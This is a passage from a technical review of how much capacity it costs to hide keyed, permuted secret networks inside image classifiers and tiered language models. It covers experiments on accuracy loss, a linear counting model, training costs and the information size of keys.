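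With group normalisation, even one hidden task noticeably increases errors. In pairs, errors on house numbers rose by 20% to 43%, depending on the partner, and errors on CIFAR-10 by 4% to 13%. The house-number scores hardly varied between runs, so chance can't explain those rises. Guo and colleagues describe the losses in pairs as negligible. That is fair in percentage points, since none exceeds 0.92, but a 43% increase in errors is still a real loss for the host.

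Both versions have the same convolutional weights, so if errors depended only on how much those weights can store, the two columns of extra errors should be similar. One difference is that each key in the batch-normalisation version comes with its own scale, shift and two running averages for every filter. ResNet50 has 26,560 filters, so each set holds about 106,000 numbers, or only 0.4% of the size of the network. But separate scales can reduce the output of filters that a task's arrangement of the weights has made useless, and increase the output of helpful ones. With group normalisation, the four networks presumably share their scales and shifts.

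Training is the other likely cause. Even with only one task, group normalisation did almost seven points worse than batch normalisation on CIFAR-100. With all four tasks, the standard deviation between runs also rose, from 0.22 to 1.05 points on CIFAR-10 and from 0.74 to 1.93 on CIFAR-100. If the weights had been unable to represent all four tasks well, all five runs should have suffered about equally. The wide spread looks more like gradient descent finding a good compromise in some runs and missing it in others, which would be a limit on effective capacity rather than on what the weights could represent.

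Guo and colleagues didn't try group normalisation with a private scale and shift for each key, which would have helped separate the two explanations. Until someone does, the 11% figure is best read as the loss to a host whose hidden networks each have a few numbers of their own. The 50% figure is closer to the loss when the networks share everything, though avoidable training problems may account for some of it.

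### Ten networks for the same task

To see how adding networks affects accuracy, Guo and colleagues trained ResNet50 with one, two, three, five and ten keys, using the same task for every key. With ten keys, the networks' average accuracy was 1.5 points lower than with one key on CIFAR-10 and 2.9 points lower on CIFAR-100. Relative to the single-task error rates above, that is about 27% and 12% more errors.

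On CIFAR-10 the loss is 0.17 points for each added network, close to the 0.21 points for each of the three added tasks in the four-task experiment. A hidden copy of the host's own task therefore caused almost as much loss as a hidden task of a different kind. On CIFAR-100 the two figures differ more, at 0.32 points for each added copy and 0.08 for each added task, but the drop behind the second figure is small enough that it could be due to chance.

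The smaller ResNet18, with about 11 million weights, lost more accuracy than ResNet50 on both datasets. This is consistent with hidden networks using spare capacity, and other methods of sharing weights show the same pattern. In the fifty-task digit experiment by Cheung and colleagues, networks with 128 units in each hidden layer lost much of their accuracy on the first task as they learned the others, while networks with 2,048 units kept almost all of it. Havasi and colleagues, whose networks take in several pictures at once, found that each classifier gradually got worse as they fitted more classifiers into a network of fixed size.

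The number of classifiers that fit in one network also depends on how they share it. *Ex uno plures* (2021) compares Havasi and colleagues' arrangement with one that uses dropout, which switches off some units during training, to give each classifier its own units. In a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, many more classifiers fit with dropout. The paper suggests that the extra inputs limit the number of classifiers in Havasi and colleagues' design, because the first layer has to take in every picture at once. A keyed permutation avoids that problem because each network runs separately.

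### Each network's share of the capacity

If $K$ networks use the same $d$ weights, a natural guess is that each has the capacity of $d/K$ weights. Guo and colleagues tested this guess against hashed networks, a method of compression from Chen, Wilson and colleagues (2015), in *Compressing Neural Networks with the Hashing Trick*. A hashed network has more connections than stored numbers. A hash function takes the position of each connection and picks one of the stored numbers to be its weight:

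$$V_{ij} = w_{h(i,j)}.$$

Here $V_{ij}$ is the weight on the connection from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$, and $h(i,j)$ is the position of that weight's value in the stored list. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a network whose 24 connections share six stored numbers. Training updates each stored number using the sum of the gradients of all the connections that use it.

The comparison works because both designs reuse each stored number about equally often. In a ResNet50 with ten keys, each stored number is used as ten weights, one in each network. In a hashed ResNet50 with a tenth of the stored numbers, each is used as about ten weights within one network. Ten such hashed networks would together store as many numbers as the one ResNet50 with ten keys. Guo and colleagues found that the individual networks had similar accuracy in the two designs, for every number of keys and on both datasets.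 Packing $K$ networks into one set of weights by permutation was thus about as good as dividing the stored numbers into $K$ separate lists and hashing each network into its own list.

The agreement with two or three keys means little, since neither design loses much accuracy there. Most of the evidence for the $1/K$ estimate comes from the results for five and ten keys on one architecture.

A network with $1/K$ of the capacity may do much better than a network of $1/K$ the size, because it keeps all its filters and connections and only reuses numbers among them. Chen and colleagues found that, for a fixed number of stored values, accuracy was best when the network had 8 to 16 times as many connections as stored values. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Hashing-Based Neural Nets* (2018), hashed networks lost an average of 2.83% in accuracy as compression rose from 1 to 128 times,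 while ordinary networks of matching size lost 8.88%.

Later measurements of hashed networks show how the loss grows over a much wider range than ten keys. *In defense of parameter sharing for model-compression* (Desai and Shrivastava, 2023) reports results for two image networks trained with an improved version of the method. The columns give the number of connections per stored number, and each entry is my average of the paper's five settings.

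| Network and task | 1.33 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 | 91.3% | 87.3% | 75.2% | 53.1% |
| VGG-11 on CIFAR-100 | 68.4% | 66.1% | 57.6% | 23.5% |

ResNet-20 has about 270,000 weights, roughly a hundredth of ResNet50's, and it lost four points of accuracy at tenfold sharing, while ResNet50 with ten keys lost 1.5. If the match between hashed and keyed networks holds at other sizes, a small host would lose more accuracy than Guo and colleagues' results suggest, and any host would lose a lot once it held hundreds of networks. Desai and Shrivastava left the batch-normalisation numbers out of the sharing, so their networks, like Guo and colleagues', had a few unshared numbers for each filter.

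### Testing whether the networks are independent

Guo and colleagues also used ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks, to test whether networks made from the same weights behave like separately trained ones. An ensemble improves on its members only if they make different mistakes. Suppose three classifiers are each wrong on 6% of pictures. A majority vote is also wrong on 6% if they always fail on the same pictures, but on only about 1% if their mistakes are unrelated.

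Real classifiers fall somewhere between, because some pictures are hard for all of them. Guo and colleagues therefore compared the keyed networks with separately trained ResNet50s and separately trained hashed networks. Averaging improved accuracy by a similar amount in all three cases. With few keys, the keyed ensemble was about as accurate as an ensemble of full, separate ResNet50s but needed only one network's weights. With five or ten keys, it was less accurate because each member was weaker.

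Havasi and colleagues trained a network with one input and several output layers, so that all its classifiers had to use the same features. The classifiers gave nearly identical predictions on every test picture, and averaging such predictions gains almost nothing. Averaging keyed networks, in contrast, gives a large gain, which is good evidence that they don't depend on common features, as the scattering of their filters would suggest.

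### Counting conditions in a linear model

A linear model shows where the $1/K$ share comes from. Take a single neuron with $d$ weights and no ReLU, and give it $K$ tasks, each with its own permutation $\pi_k$ and $n$ training examples. For an input $\mathbf{x}$, the output on task $k$ is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{d} w_{\pi_k(j)}\,x_j = \sum_{m=1}^{d} w_m\,x_{\pi_k^{-1}(m)}.$$

The right-hand side leaves the weights in place and moves the inputs instead. Writing $\mathbf{z}_{k,i}$ for the rearranged inputs of example $i$ in task $k$, and $y_{k,i}$ for its correct answer, a perfect fit to every task requires

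$$\mathbf{z}_{k,i}\cdot\mathbf{w} = y_{k,i} \qquad \text{for all } k = 1,\dots,K \text{ and } i = 1,\dots,n.$$

These are $Kn$ linear equations in $d$ unknowns. If no equation's left-hand side is a linear combination of the others', some set of weights satisfies them all, whatever the answers are. Random inputs and permutations almost always meet this condition when $Kn \le d$. No inputs can meet it when $Kn > d$, and some error then remains for almost any set of answers. Each task can therefore have at most $d/K$ examples, which is the same $1/K$ share as before.

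With 100 weights and 30 examples per task, three tasks need 90 equations and fit exactly. A fourth brings the number to 120. If the answers are random numbers centred on zero and unrelated to the inputs, the best compromise leaves on average a share $1 - d/(Kn)$ of their squared size unexplained:

| Tasks | Equations | Weights still free | Squared size left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 70 | 0 |
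| 2 | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| 3 | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 | 120 | 0 | 17% |
| 5 | 150 | 0 | 33% |
| 10 | 300 | 0 | 67% |

The same counting explains why a hidden copy of the host's own task can limit what else the host learns. Suppose a host has two weights and one example, with inputs (2, 1) and the correct answer 5. The example requires $2w_1 + w_2 = 5$. If a second task has the same example and uses the weights in the same order, which is the extreme case of feature sharing, it repeats that equation and adds no constraint. If the second task uses the weights in reverse order, it requires $w_1 + 2w_2 = 5$, and only $w_1 = w_2 = 5/3$ satisfies both equations. Without the permuted copy, the host could also have learned a second example that required $w_1 - w_2 = 1$, by using the weights 2 and 1. With the copy, it can't. In the larger model, a copy of a 30-example task adds no equations if it shares the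 host's features and 30 if it uses permuted weights.

The linear model has a sharp threshold, whereas ResNet50's accuracy fell gradually. This is partly because the equations concern training examples, while the experiments measured accuracy on new pictures. In the two-weight example, gradient descent starting from zero would give the host alone the weights 2 and 1, so it would output 2 for a new input of (1, 0). With the permuted copy added, the host still gets its training example right, but its output for the new input drops to 5/3. A hidden task can change the host's outputs on new inputs long before there are too few weights to fit all the training examples.

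Real tasks also have patterns, so 50,000 pictures impose fewer than 50,000 independent conditions. No one knows what value of $n$ to use for CIFAR-10. The model explains the direction of the results and the $1/K$ share, but it can't predict how many hidden networks a particular ResNet will hold.

Cheung and colleagues add up keyed sets of weights, and they derive how much the sets interfere when each is trained separately. For $K$ networks and a neuron with $M$ inputs, the variance of the interference, relative to the squared signal, is proportional to $(K-1)/M$, so it grows steadily with each added network and shrinks as layers get wider. Joint training can do better by adjusting the weights to cancel some of the interference.

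### Small pictures and a large host

ResNet50 is large for these tasks. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures, so the network has about 500 weights for each one. ImageNet, the kind of dataset it was designed for, has about 1.28 million, or 20 weights per picture. Havasi and colleagues failed to fit two independent ImageNet classifiers into ResNet50. They didn't use a keyed permutation, but their result is a reason not to assume that a host can hold a second network with little loss of accuracy when its own task already needs most of its capacity.

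The measurements are also incomplete. The error bars for the ten-key experiment show how much the keys differed, so they don't show how much the result would vary if someone repeated the training. Guo and colleagues report only accuracy and not the loss, which would reflect a classifier becoming less confident in its correct answers even if its accuracy stayed the same.

*RanDeS* (Zhou, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) is a later, larger study of vision models that tests something slightly different. The researchers took eight copies of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with descriptions, each fine-tuned on a different classification dataset. They kept the original CLIP weights and stored only the sum of the eight sets of changes, after scrambling each set with its own random seed. The eight separate models averaged 90.3% accuracy, while merging the changes without scrambling gave 69.8%.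 Shuffling the order of the layers in each set raised this to 81.3%. Also flipping the signs of random columns raised it to 89.9%, which is about 4% more errors than the separate models made.

With a fine-grained scramble, a modern vision model can hold eight sets of changes that barely interfere with one another. But the eight models all rely on the features of the original CLIP, which Zhou and colleagues store separately, so each set of changes holds far less than a complete network would. The small loss in performance doesn't carry over to hidden networks that have to learn everything from scratch.

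*Matryoshka* describes another way of sharing a host's weights and reports hiding eight secret models in one host with almost no loss on the host's own task. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* tests keyed permutations at a larger scale, using language models with up to 650 million weights instead of image models.

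## A language model with a second, keyed arrangement of its weights

Language models are a harder test of shared weights than small image classifiers. They always have more text to learn from, so there is less reason to expect spare capacity. El Feghali, Patel and colleagues ran such a test in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (June 2026), using Tiered Language Models. These models are meant for access control. A developer publishes all the weights and discloses that they contain a second network. Anyone can run the host, and approved users get a key that turns it into the secret network, which has extra abilities. The team trained models of two sizes from scratch, with about 180 million and 650 million weights.

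### Swapping heads and neurons between layers

Almost all current language models are transformers. For each token, a transformer keeps a list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. Attention heads add information from earlier tokens, and neurons add the result of a small calculation on the current token. Each neuron has one set of weights for reading the list and another for writing to it. Since all layers read and write the same list, a head or neuron from one layer also fits into another.

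The key is a list of swaps, each of which exchanges two heads or two neurons in different layers, along with all their weights. El Feghali and colleagues count 2 head swaps and 878 neuron swaps for the 180M model, and 5 and 2,742 for the 650M model. Repeating the swaps restores the host exactly.

*Implementing Binary Transformers with Approximate Memories* (2026) shows that swaps within a layer leave a transformer's function unchanged. The same would be true of moving whole filters, together with their connections, within a layer of an image classifier. Moving a neuron to another layer changes its input. Suppose the running list is a single number, 4. Neuron A adds the amount by which the number exceeds 2, and neuron B adds twice the amount by which it exceeds 3. In the same layer, both receive 4 and each adds 2, so the result is 8 in either order. With A in the first layer and B in the second,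 A turns 4 into 6, and B turns 6 into 12. If they swap layers, B turns 4 into 6, and A turns 6 into 10.

Most of the experiments use a "5% key", which moves 5% of the attention heads and neurons, according to the model card for McGill-NLP's *TLM-70M*, a later model from the same group at McGill University. The key moves a smaller share of all the weights because it does not move the table that turns tokens into numbers. In TLM-70M, heads and neurons hold about 47 million of the 67 million weights, so a 5% key moves roughly 3.5% of the total.

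### Why a finished model can't simply take a key

El Feghali and colleagues also tried applying a key to Qwen-3-8B, a finished language model with 8 billion weights that had not received the special training. They made random swaps of the same kind and measured the model's score on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. With 5% of the model involved in swaps, the score fell from 74.7% to 50.8%.

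MMLU questions have four options, so guessing gets 25% right. The model therefore lost nearly half of its margin over guessing. (The paper puts chance at about 10%, which makes the damage look smaller than it was.)

In a second test, the researchers applied a key to an ordinary 180M model that had never trained with one. Its loss on English web text rose above 5 nats, compared with 3.13 nats for the secret network in the 180M tiered model. Fine-tuning the ordinary model on Spanish with the swaps in place repaired some of the damage, but its English never became as good as that of either network in the tiered model.

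These results show that spare capacity alone doesn't give a model a second working arrangement. Researchers can often delete whole layers from large language models without much harm, yet misplacing one in twenty heads or neurons did serious damage. A misplaced neuron still adds its output to the running list, where later layers may process it as a different signal. The rest of the network therefore has to learn to work with the neuron in both places.

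### Joint pretraining

Pretraining is the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict ordinary text. In a tiered model, both networks pretrain on the same public text. This makes the secret network a working language model but does not yet teach it any private material.

Let $\theta$ be all the weights in the host's order and $K(\theta)$ the same weights after the key's swaps. $S$ is the set of weights that the key moves, and $R$ is the rest. If $L_{\text{pub}}$ is the loss on public text, the two groups of weights use different gradients:

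$$
\begin{aligned}
g_S &= \nabla_S L_{\text{pub}}(K(\theta)), \\
g_R &= \lambda_1 \nabla_R L_{\text{pub}}(\theta) + \lambda_2 \nabla_R L_{\text{pub}}(K(\theta)), \qquad \lambda_1 = \lambda_2 = 0.5.
\end{aligned}
$$

Both networks contribute equally to training the weights that stay in place, but only the secret network contributes to training the swapped weights, even though the host also uses them in other layers.

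In the earlier example with four weights, the host's gradient kept $w_4$ from rising above 1.3. If $w_4$ were a swapped weight in a tiered model, it would rise to 1.4. $w_2$, on which the two gradients cancelled, would move from −1 to −0.8, which would increase the host's error.

El Feghali and colleagues chose this rule so that the host would learn to work around the swapped heads and neurons. The host can adjust only its other weights, which must give good predictions despite contributions from parts that are being trained to work in another layer. If the host depends little on these parts, later changes to them should do it little harm.

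The 180M model trained on 18 billion tokens and the 650M model on 65 billion, or about 100 tokens per weight each. All the text came from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. After this stage, the two networks in a model behave much alike. For example, when the prompt is the start of a tomato sauce recipe and a question about how to deepen the flavour, the 180M host's answer is lemon juice, and the secret network's is tomato paste and olive oil.

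### Private fine-tuning

The second stage teaches the secret network something that the host should not be able to do. Only the swapped weights can change, and everything else stays frozen. But the host also contains the swapped weights, so any change made for the secret network alters the host's predictions as well. The loss therefore includes a penalty on such changes:

$$
L_{\text{ft}}(S) = L_{\text{priv}}(K(\theta)) + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{before}} \,\|\, p_{\text{now}}\big), \qquad \beta = 0.1.
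$$

$L_{\text{priv}}$ is the secret network's loss on the private material. The host's predictions on public text are $p_{\text{before}}$ at the end of pretraining and $p_{\text{now}}$ at the current step. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the second set of predictions has moved from the first:

$$
\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_t p(t)\,\ln\frac{p(t)}{q(t)},
$$

where $t$ runs over the possible next tokens. Suppose the host used to give two tokens a probability of 0.5 each and now gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence is 0.02 nats, and with $\beta$ at 0.1 it adds 0.002 to the loss. A further small penalty keeps the swapped weights from growing large.

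With $\beta$ at 0.1, the penalty is fairly lenient, since any improvement of more than 0.01 nats on the private text outweighs 0.1 nats of drift in the host. The host's loss on public text still stayed almost flat, which suggests that the swapped weights could learn the new material without disturbing the host much.

Some conflict remains between the secret network and public behaviour, and the developer can partly choose how much the host loses at this stage. When El Feghali and colleagues lowered $\beta$, the secret network learned Spanish better, but public behaviour drifted further. They also replaced the penalty with ordinary training on public text, mixed in with the private material. That version reached a much lower loss on Spanish but did slightly worse on public text.

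### What the secret network learned

El Feghali and colleagues tested three kinds of private material, each with a 5% key.

| Private material | Size of model | Secret network | Host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish web text | 180M and 650M | Learned to continue Spanish text | Did not learn Spanish |
| Instructions with model answers | 650M | Win rate above 85% | Win rate about 15% |
| Biographies of 400 invented people | 180M | Recalled all of them | Recalled none |

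The secret network's Spanish was fluent but didn't always make sense. Given the opening "La capital de España es" ("The capital of Spain is"), the 650M secret network added that it is one of the cities in the province of Madrid. The host treated "es" as the start of "español" and began repeating itself. The 650M model gave similar results with Portuguese.

For a fairer comparison, the researchers fine-tuned an ordinary 180M model on the same Spanish text, letting only the same subset of weights change and making no swaps. Its final loss on Spanish was about the same as the secret network's, so the swaps did little to worsen the secret network's performance on Spanish. A model that could change all its weights might have learned more.

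The win rates come from AlpacaEval, in which a language model judges which of two answers to an instruction is better. A rate of 85% means the judge preferred the secret network's answers in most pairs. It doesn't measure what share of instructions the network can carry out. When both networks were asked for commentary on the last seconds of a championship game, the secret network described a quarterback's pass to a receiver in the end zone, while the host kept repeating that the pass was a touchdown pass.

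Each biography gave a person's age, profession, hobby and salary, and the researchers trained the secret network on all 24 orders of these four statements. They then supplied three statements and asked for the missing one. They also fine-tuned the host on half of the biographies to see whether it would recall the rest. It recalled none of them, even after 100 passes through the data. Password-locked models, which show an ability only when the prompt contains a password, are easier to unlock by fine-tuning.

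The biographies show a clean separation, but they use very little capacity. With 64 possible ages, about 400 professions and hobbies and 400,000 possible salaries, one person's details take up about 39 bits, and the details of all 400 people take up about 15,600 bits, or 2 kilobytes. At the 3.6 bits per weight that Morris and colleagues measured, 3 million weights could store about 700 times as much, so the experiment can't show what would happen to the host if the private material came close to filling the swapped weights.

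### Six per cent more training

To measure how much joint pretraining slowed the host's learning, El Feghali and colleagues trained an ordinary 180M model under the same conditions and compared the two models' loss on public text. Over the last part of training, the loss curves were nearly parallel, and the host needed about 6% more steps than the ordinary model to reach the same loss. For the full run of 45,776 steps, that would be about 2,700 more steps, or a little over a billion more tokens.

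This figure comes from one size of model and depends somewhat on the training schedule. The learning rate falls towards the end of a run, which affects how quickly the loss drops, so a new run planned to be 6% longer might not close the gap exactly.

Joint pretraining also takes more computation, roughly double if both networks run at every step. Running the secret network only at every twentieth step cut the extra computation to about 5%, and the network's loss on public text came close to that of a secret network that ran at every step. After fine-tuning on Spanish, the difference had almost disappeared.

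A developer who wanted the host to be as good as an ordinary model would need about 11% more computation in total, because each step takes 5% more work and the host needs 6% more steps. This assumes the 6% stays the same when the secret network runs less often, which is reasonable because the host's loss didn't depend on how often the secret network ran.

### Why the 6% is not a pure capacity cost

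The 6% is a doubtful measure of how much of a language model's capacity a second network takes up. Under the training rule, a tiered host never adjusts the swapped weights, so it would probably learn more slowly even if the network had plenty of spare capacity. In the image classifiers of Guo and colleagues, by contrast, every weight learned from both tasks, and the host lost accuracy only where the tasks competed.

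A rough calculation suggests that the rule could explain all the extra training the host needed. The 650M secret network's loss on public text was 2.79 nats, 0.34 lower than the 180M one's. It had 3.6 times as many weights and trained on 3.6 times as much text. On average, 1% more of both lowered the loss by about 0.0026 nats. If weights and text contributed equally, 6% more text would lower the loss by about 0.008 nats, and losing 5% of the weights would raise it by about 0.007. A host that got no use from its swapped heads and neurons would then need roughly the amount of extra training that El Feghali and colleagues measured.

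The frequency experiment fits this explanation. If the secret network's gradients had been pulling the unswapped weights away from values that suited the host, running the secret network a twentieth as often should have helped the host, but it made no difference. This evidence is weaker than it looks because both networks were learning from the same public text, so the secret network's gradients may have helped the host about as often as they hindered it.

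Two further training runs would help explain why the host needed 6% more steps. One would train an ordinary model without the 5% of heads and neurons that the key would have moved. If it also needed 6% more steps, the loss of those parts would account for the host's whole slowdown. The other would train a tiered model whose swapped weights learn from both networks, which would show how much the host gains from adjusting them. Without such runs, the 6% applies only to this design and is neither an upper nor a lower limit on how much a second network must slow a language model's training.

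The 6% also excludes any effect of the private abilities on the host, because the secret network acquires those abilities only after pretraining. Any further harm to the host must appear during fine-tuning.

### Larger keys and more keys

El Feghali and colleagues found that larger keys slightly raised both networks' loss on public text. They tested several key sizes at 180M, and compared a 10% key with a 5% one at 650M. This fits both explanations of the 6%, because a larger key takes more heads and neurons away from the host and also requires the other weights to work with more rearrangement. In fine-tuning, though, a larger key helped the secret network, which had more weights to change and reached a lower loss on Spanish.

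To test several secret networks, the researchers trained a 180M model with three keys, each covering a different 5% of the heads and neurons. A user at the first level applies one key, at the second two, and at the third all three. The researchers fine-tuned the model on German at the first level, then Turkish at the second and Spanish at the third, using 2 billion tokens for each language. At every stage, only the newest key's weights could change, and extra penalties protected the languages already learned.

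All three languages survived the later stages. The host's loss on public text varied by less than 0.005 nats during fine-tuning, a change of at most half a per cent in the typical probability of the correct token. This figure compares the host with itself at the end of pretraining rather than with an untiered model, so it leaves out any harm the three keys had already done to the host during pretraining. By the rough conversion above, the 6% gap is only about 0.008 nats, so a change of nearly 0.005 nats would not be negligible by comparison.

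The missing figure can't be calculated by simply multiplying 6%. During joint pretraining, the three secret networks were trained in turn. On the first network's turn, the host couldn't update the first key's weights, but both networks updated the weights of the other two keys. On the third network's turn, the host couldn't update any of the three sets. Averaged over the cycle, the host lost about as many updates as it would have with a single 10% key. It is unknown whether it also lost twice as much performance.

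### A variant of the host

The keyed permutation in image classifiers breaks up every filter. In a tiered language model, a 5% key leaves about 95% of the attention heads and neurons in place and moves the rest intact, so a moved neuron still detects the same pattern in whatever input it receives.

The two networks can therefore share most of their features. A secret network that learns Spanish starts with everything the model has learned from English text, and it can keep using the frozen weights. It is better described as a variant of the host than a separate network. The eight sets of changes to CLIP that Zhou and colleagues stored together also depended on a common model.

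This probably explains much of why the host's loss rose by only 0.008 nats. When ten independent image classifiers shared one set of weights, each behaved as if it had a tenth of the capacity. If two independent language models had to share weights in that way, each would have roughly half the capacity, and the host's loss would presumably rise by far more, though no one has measured this. El Feghali and colleagues' results show that adding a modest private ability to a language model can raise the host's loss only slightly when most of the network serves both purposes, but they don't show that a language model has room for a second, unrelated one.

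### Related designs and later models

Two later access-control methods help interpret these figures, although neither uses a keyed permutation. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes GRAM, which adds small groups of neurons to each layer, one for every sensitive subject. Text on a subject always trains that subject's group and only sometimes trains the rest of the network. Deleting the group after training removes most of what the model learned about the subject.

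Roland and colleagues score a model by the share of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss. On this scale, the tiered host's 6% is a score of about 0.94. GRAM also scored 0.94 on general text in an experiment with children's stories and a model of 26 million weights. Roland and colleagues then trained separate models without some or all of the restricted stories, a comparison the tiered experiment lacks, and these scored 0.96. Most of GRAM's shortfall therefore appeared even in models with no removable parts, because they had been trained on less text. That leaves only about 0.02 attributable to keeping several abilities apart in one network.

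In another experiment, Roland and colleagues raised the number of restricted subjects from 4 to 20 while keeping the total amount of restricted text the same. The score on general text stayed at around 0.88, so the amount of separate material may matter more than the number of parts it's divided into. They also trained models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, and GRAM stayed close to the separately trained models at every size. A tiered model could behave differently at that scale, since its swapped parts remain in the host instead of being removed.

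Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026), in *Capability-Gated Language Models*, give a reason for caution about adding up harms to a host. They restrict Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion weights, by switching off parts of its weight matrices, with a different pattern for each group of users. Some restrictions that did no harm alone damaged general knowledge and fluency when combined. Accuracy can hide damage until it passes a threshold. Suppose the correct answer leads its nearest rival by 1 point, and each of two restrictions reduces the lead by 0.6. The model still answers correctly under either restriction, but not under both. Measuring the host's loss in nats would usually reveal the first reduction.

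El Feghali and colleagues' models stop at 650 million weights, and they say the two networks might interfere differently in larger ones. A newer series from their group could show the trend at small sizes. It runs from McGill-NLP's *TLM-20M*, with 22 million weights, to a 650M model. Every model whose card gives its details has a 5% key, about 100 training tokens per weight and an unkeyed counterpart with the same architecture and amount of training. The original 180M model has 12 layers instead of the series' 16, so it doesn't belong on the same curve. The cards don't list the losses, and it is still unknown whether the 6% shrinks or grows with model size.

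## How much of the hidden network is in the weights and how much in the key

A second network can use up a host's capacity only if its skill is stored in the host's weights rather than supplied by the key. An experiment by Guo and colleagues shows that a key can supply the skill if the key is allowed to be any reordering of the weights.

One experiment used two ResNet50s with group normalisation, one trained only on CIFAR-100 and the other only on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-100 network's weights were then reordered to resemble the CIFAR-10 network's as closely as possible. The reordered network classified 90.6% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 93.35% for the network trained on CIFAR-10. No one had hidden a CIFAR-10 classifier in the CIFAR-100 network, so its ability to classify CIFAR-10 images must have come from the reordering.

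Min-cost matching gives each of the host's weights a position in the dedicated network so that the total difference between the two sets of weights is as small as possible. If the difference is measured as absolute or squared difference, the best matching puts the host's largest weight where the dedicated network has its largest, the second largest where it has its second largest, and so on. A host layer with weights (3, −1, 2, 1) and a target of (0.8, 2.9, −1.2, 2.1) would become (1, 3, −1, 2), with every weight within 0.2 of its target. Guo and colleagues rounded the weights to two decimal places to speed up the matching and restored the full values for testing.

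| Host trained on | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 after reordering | Accuracy on house numbers after reordering |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | – | 95.36% |
| CIFAR-100 | 90.60% | 93.02% |
| House numbers | 91.46% | – |
| Traffic signs | 89.51% | 93.45% |
| *Dedicated network, for comparison* | 93.35% | 97.87% |

What the host had learned seems to have made little difference. The best CIFAR-10 classifier came from the house-number network, although CIFAR-100's pictures are much more like CIFAR-10's. The paper doesn't report the spread between runs for the reordered networks, so their ranking may be due to chance.

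The reordered networks were still worse than a network hidden by joint training. The CIFAR-10 network trained jointly with a CIFAR-100 network had an error of 7.16%, compared with 9.4% for the reordered one, which therefore made about 31% more mistakes. (The paper's text gives the jointly trained network's error as 8.16%, but its table shows an accuracy of 92.84%, which means an error of 7.16%.)

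### Why almost any set of weights will do

Qiu and Suda (2020), in *Train-by-Reconnect*, offer a likely explanation for why matching works. They examined a layer of VGG-16 with 4,096 neurons, each with its own list of incoming weights. The lists look like noise when plotted in their original order, but they almost coincide once each is sorted by size. Qiu and Suda found the same pattern in ResNet50 and every other trained image network they checked. The neurons therefore differ mainly in which input gets which weight, and much less in the weight values themselves.

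They then trained networks only by reordering each neuron's random starting weights. An ordinary optimiser adjusts the weights for a set number of steps. Each neuron then gets its starting values back, with the largest placed where the optimised weight is largest, the second largest where it is second largest, and so on. If a neuron starts with (0.5, −0.3, 0.1) and the optimiser turns these into (0.2, 0.4, −0.6), the neuron receives (0.1, 0.5, −0.3). The process then repeats.

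A small convolutional network that started with half its weights at zero reached about 88.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 this way. Ordinary training usually did slightly better, so the exact values matter a little. In an extreme test, Qiu and Suda gave a linear classifier of handwritten digits only two weight values, 0 and 0.08. Rearranging the weights brought its accuracy to about 85.5%, although the two values contain no information about digits.

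*Neural Networks Trained by Weight Permutation are Universal Approximators* (2024) proves that a network with suitable random starting weights can approximate any continuous function of one variable as closely as desired just by reordering those weights. Some common ways of choosing the starting weights don't work, so the values can't be completely arbitrary.

### Counting the orderings

A list of $d$ different weights has $d!$ orderings. For the convolutional layer with 36,864 weights, Guo and colleagues give

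$$36{,}864! \approx 1.21 \times 10^{152336}.$$

Picking one item out of $M$ takes $\log_2 M$ bits, so specifying one of these orderings takes about 506,000 bits, or 13.7 bits per weight. Storing the weights at 16 bits each takes about 590,000 bits. A key that can specify any ordering is therefore nearly as large as the layer it rearranges.

Not all of those bits matter to the skill, because swapping two nearly equal weights changes almost nothing. In the matching experiment, weights that rounded to the same two decimals were interchangeable. If the layer's weights have a standard deviation of 0.059, a usual starting value for filters with 576 inputs, specifying an arrangement of the rounded values takes about 4.6 bits per weight, or 170,000 bits for the layer. That is more than the 3.6 bits per weight that Morris and colleagues found language models could memorise. The comparison is loose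 because the networks are of different kinds, but an unrestricted reordering can hold enough information to specify a whole trained network.

The keys in the earlier experiments are far shorter. Guo and colleagues describe keys of a few hundred bits. A 256-bit key can produce only $2^{256}$, or about $10^{77}$, of the layer's $10^{152336}$ orderings, and the same key also sets the order in every other layer of ResNet50. The key amounts to about a hundred-thousandth of a bit per weight.

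Choosing such a key after training would help very little. Suppose 10,000 pictures have random labels from ten classes. A reordering of a network that never saw the labels should get about 10% right, and even the best of $2^{256}$ reorderings would probably get no more than about 16%. Real labels follow patterns, and a reordering might happen to detect a feature that classifies many pictures correctly, so the best one could exceed 16% on CIFAR-10. But a 256-bit key can't contain more than 256 bits of information about the task, no matter how someone chooses it.

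### A key that could have held the answers

*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* gives the key of the 180M tiered language model a minimum size of 5.85 KiB, or about 47,900 bits. El Feghali and colleagues calculate sizes like this from the number of ways to choose $k$ swaps among $N$ heads or neurons:

$$M(N,k) = \frac{N!}{(N-2k)!\,2^k\,k!}.$$

The number of bits is $\log_2 M$, summed over heads and neurons. For the 880 swaps the paper lists for this model, the formula appears to give only a little over 2 KiB, assuming the key moves about 5% of the neurons, so the published size may refer to a key with more swaps. Either way, the key is tiny compared with 180 million weights.

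The key doesn't contain the biographies, because El Feghali and colleagues generated it at random before the model trained on any of them. The key's size alone wouldn't show this, since even a 2 KiB key has room for the private details of all 400 invented people, which take up about 15,600 bits.

The secret network still needs almost the entire key. With random parts of the key applied, recall of the biographies stayed near zero until more than 90% of the swaps were in place. The weights were trained to work in one particular arrangement, and even a few misplaced heads or neurons can disrupt it, so this result doesn't show that the last few swaps contain the facts.

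El Feghali and colleagues found that a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights trained for a new task, learned Spanish about as well as the secret network did, with only 1% as many weights as the 180M model. The adapter takes up about 3 MiB, roughly 500 times as much as the published key. It contains the Spanish knowledge gained in training, whereas the key only lets someone use knowledge already in the released weights.

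### Good networks inside random ones

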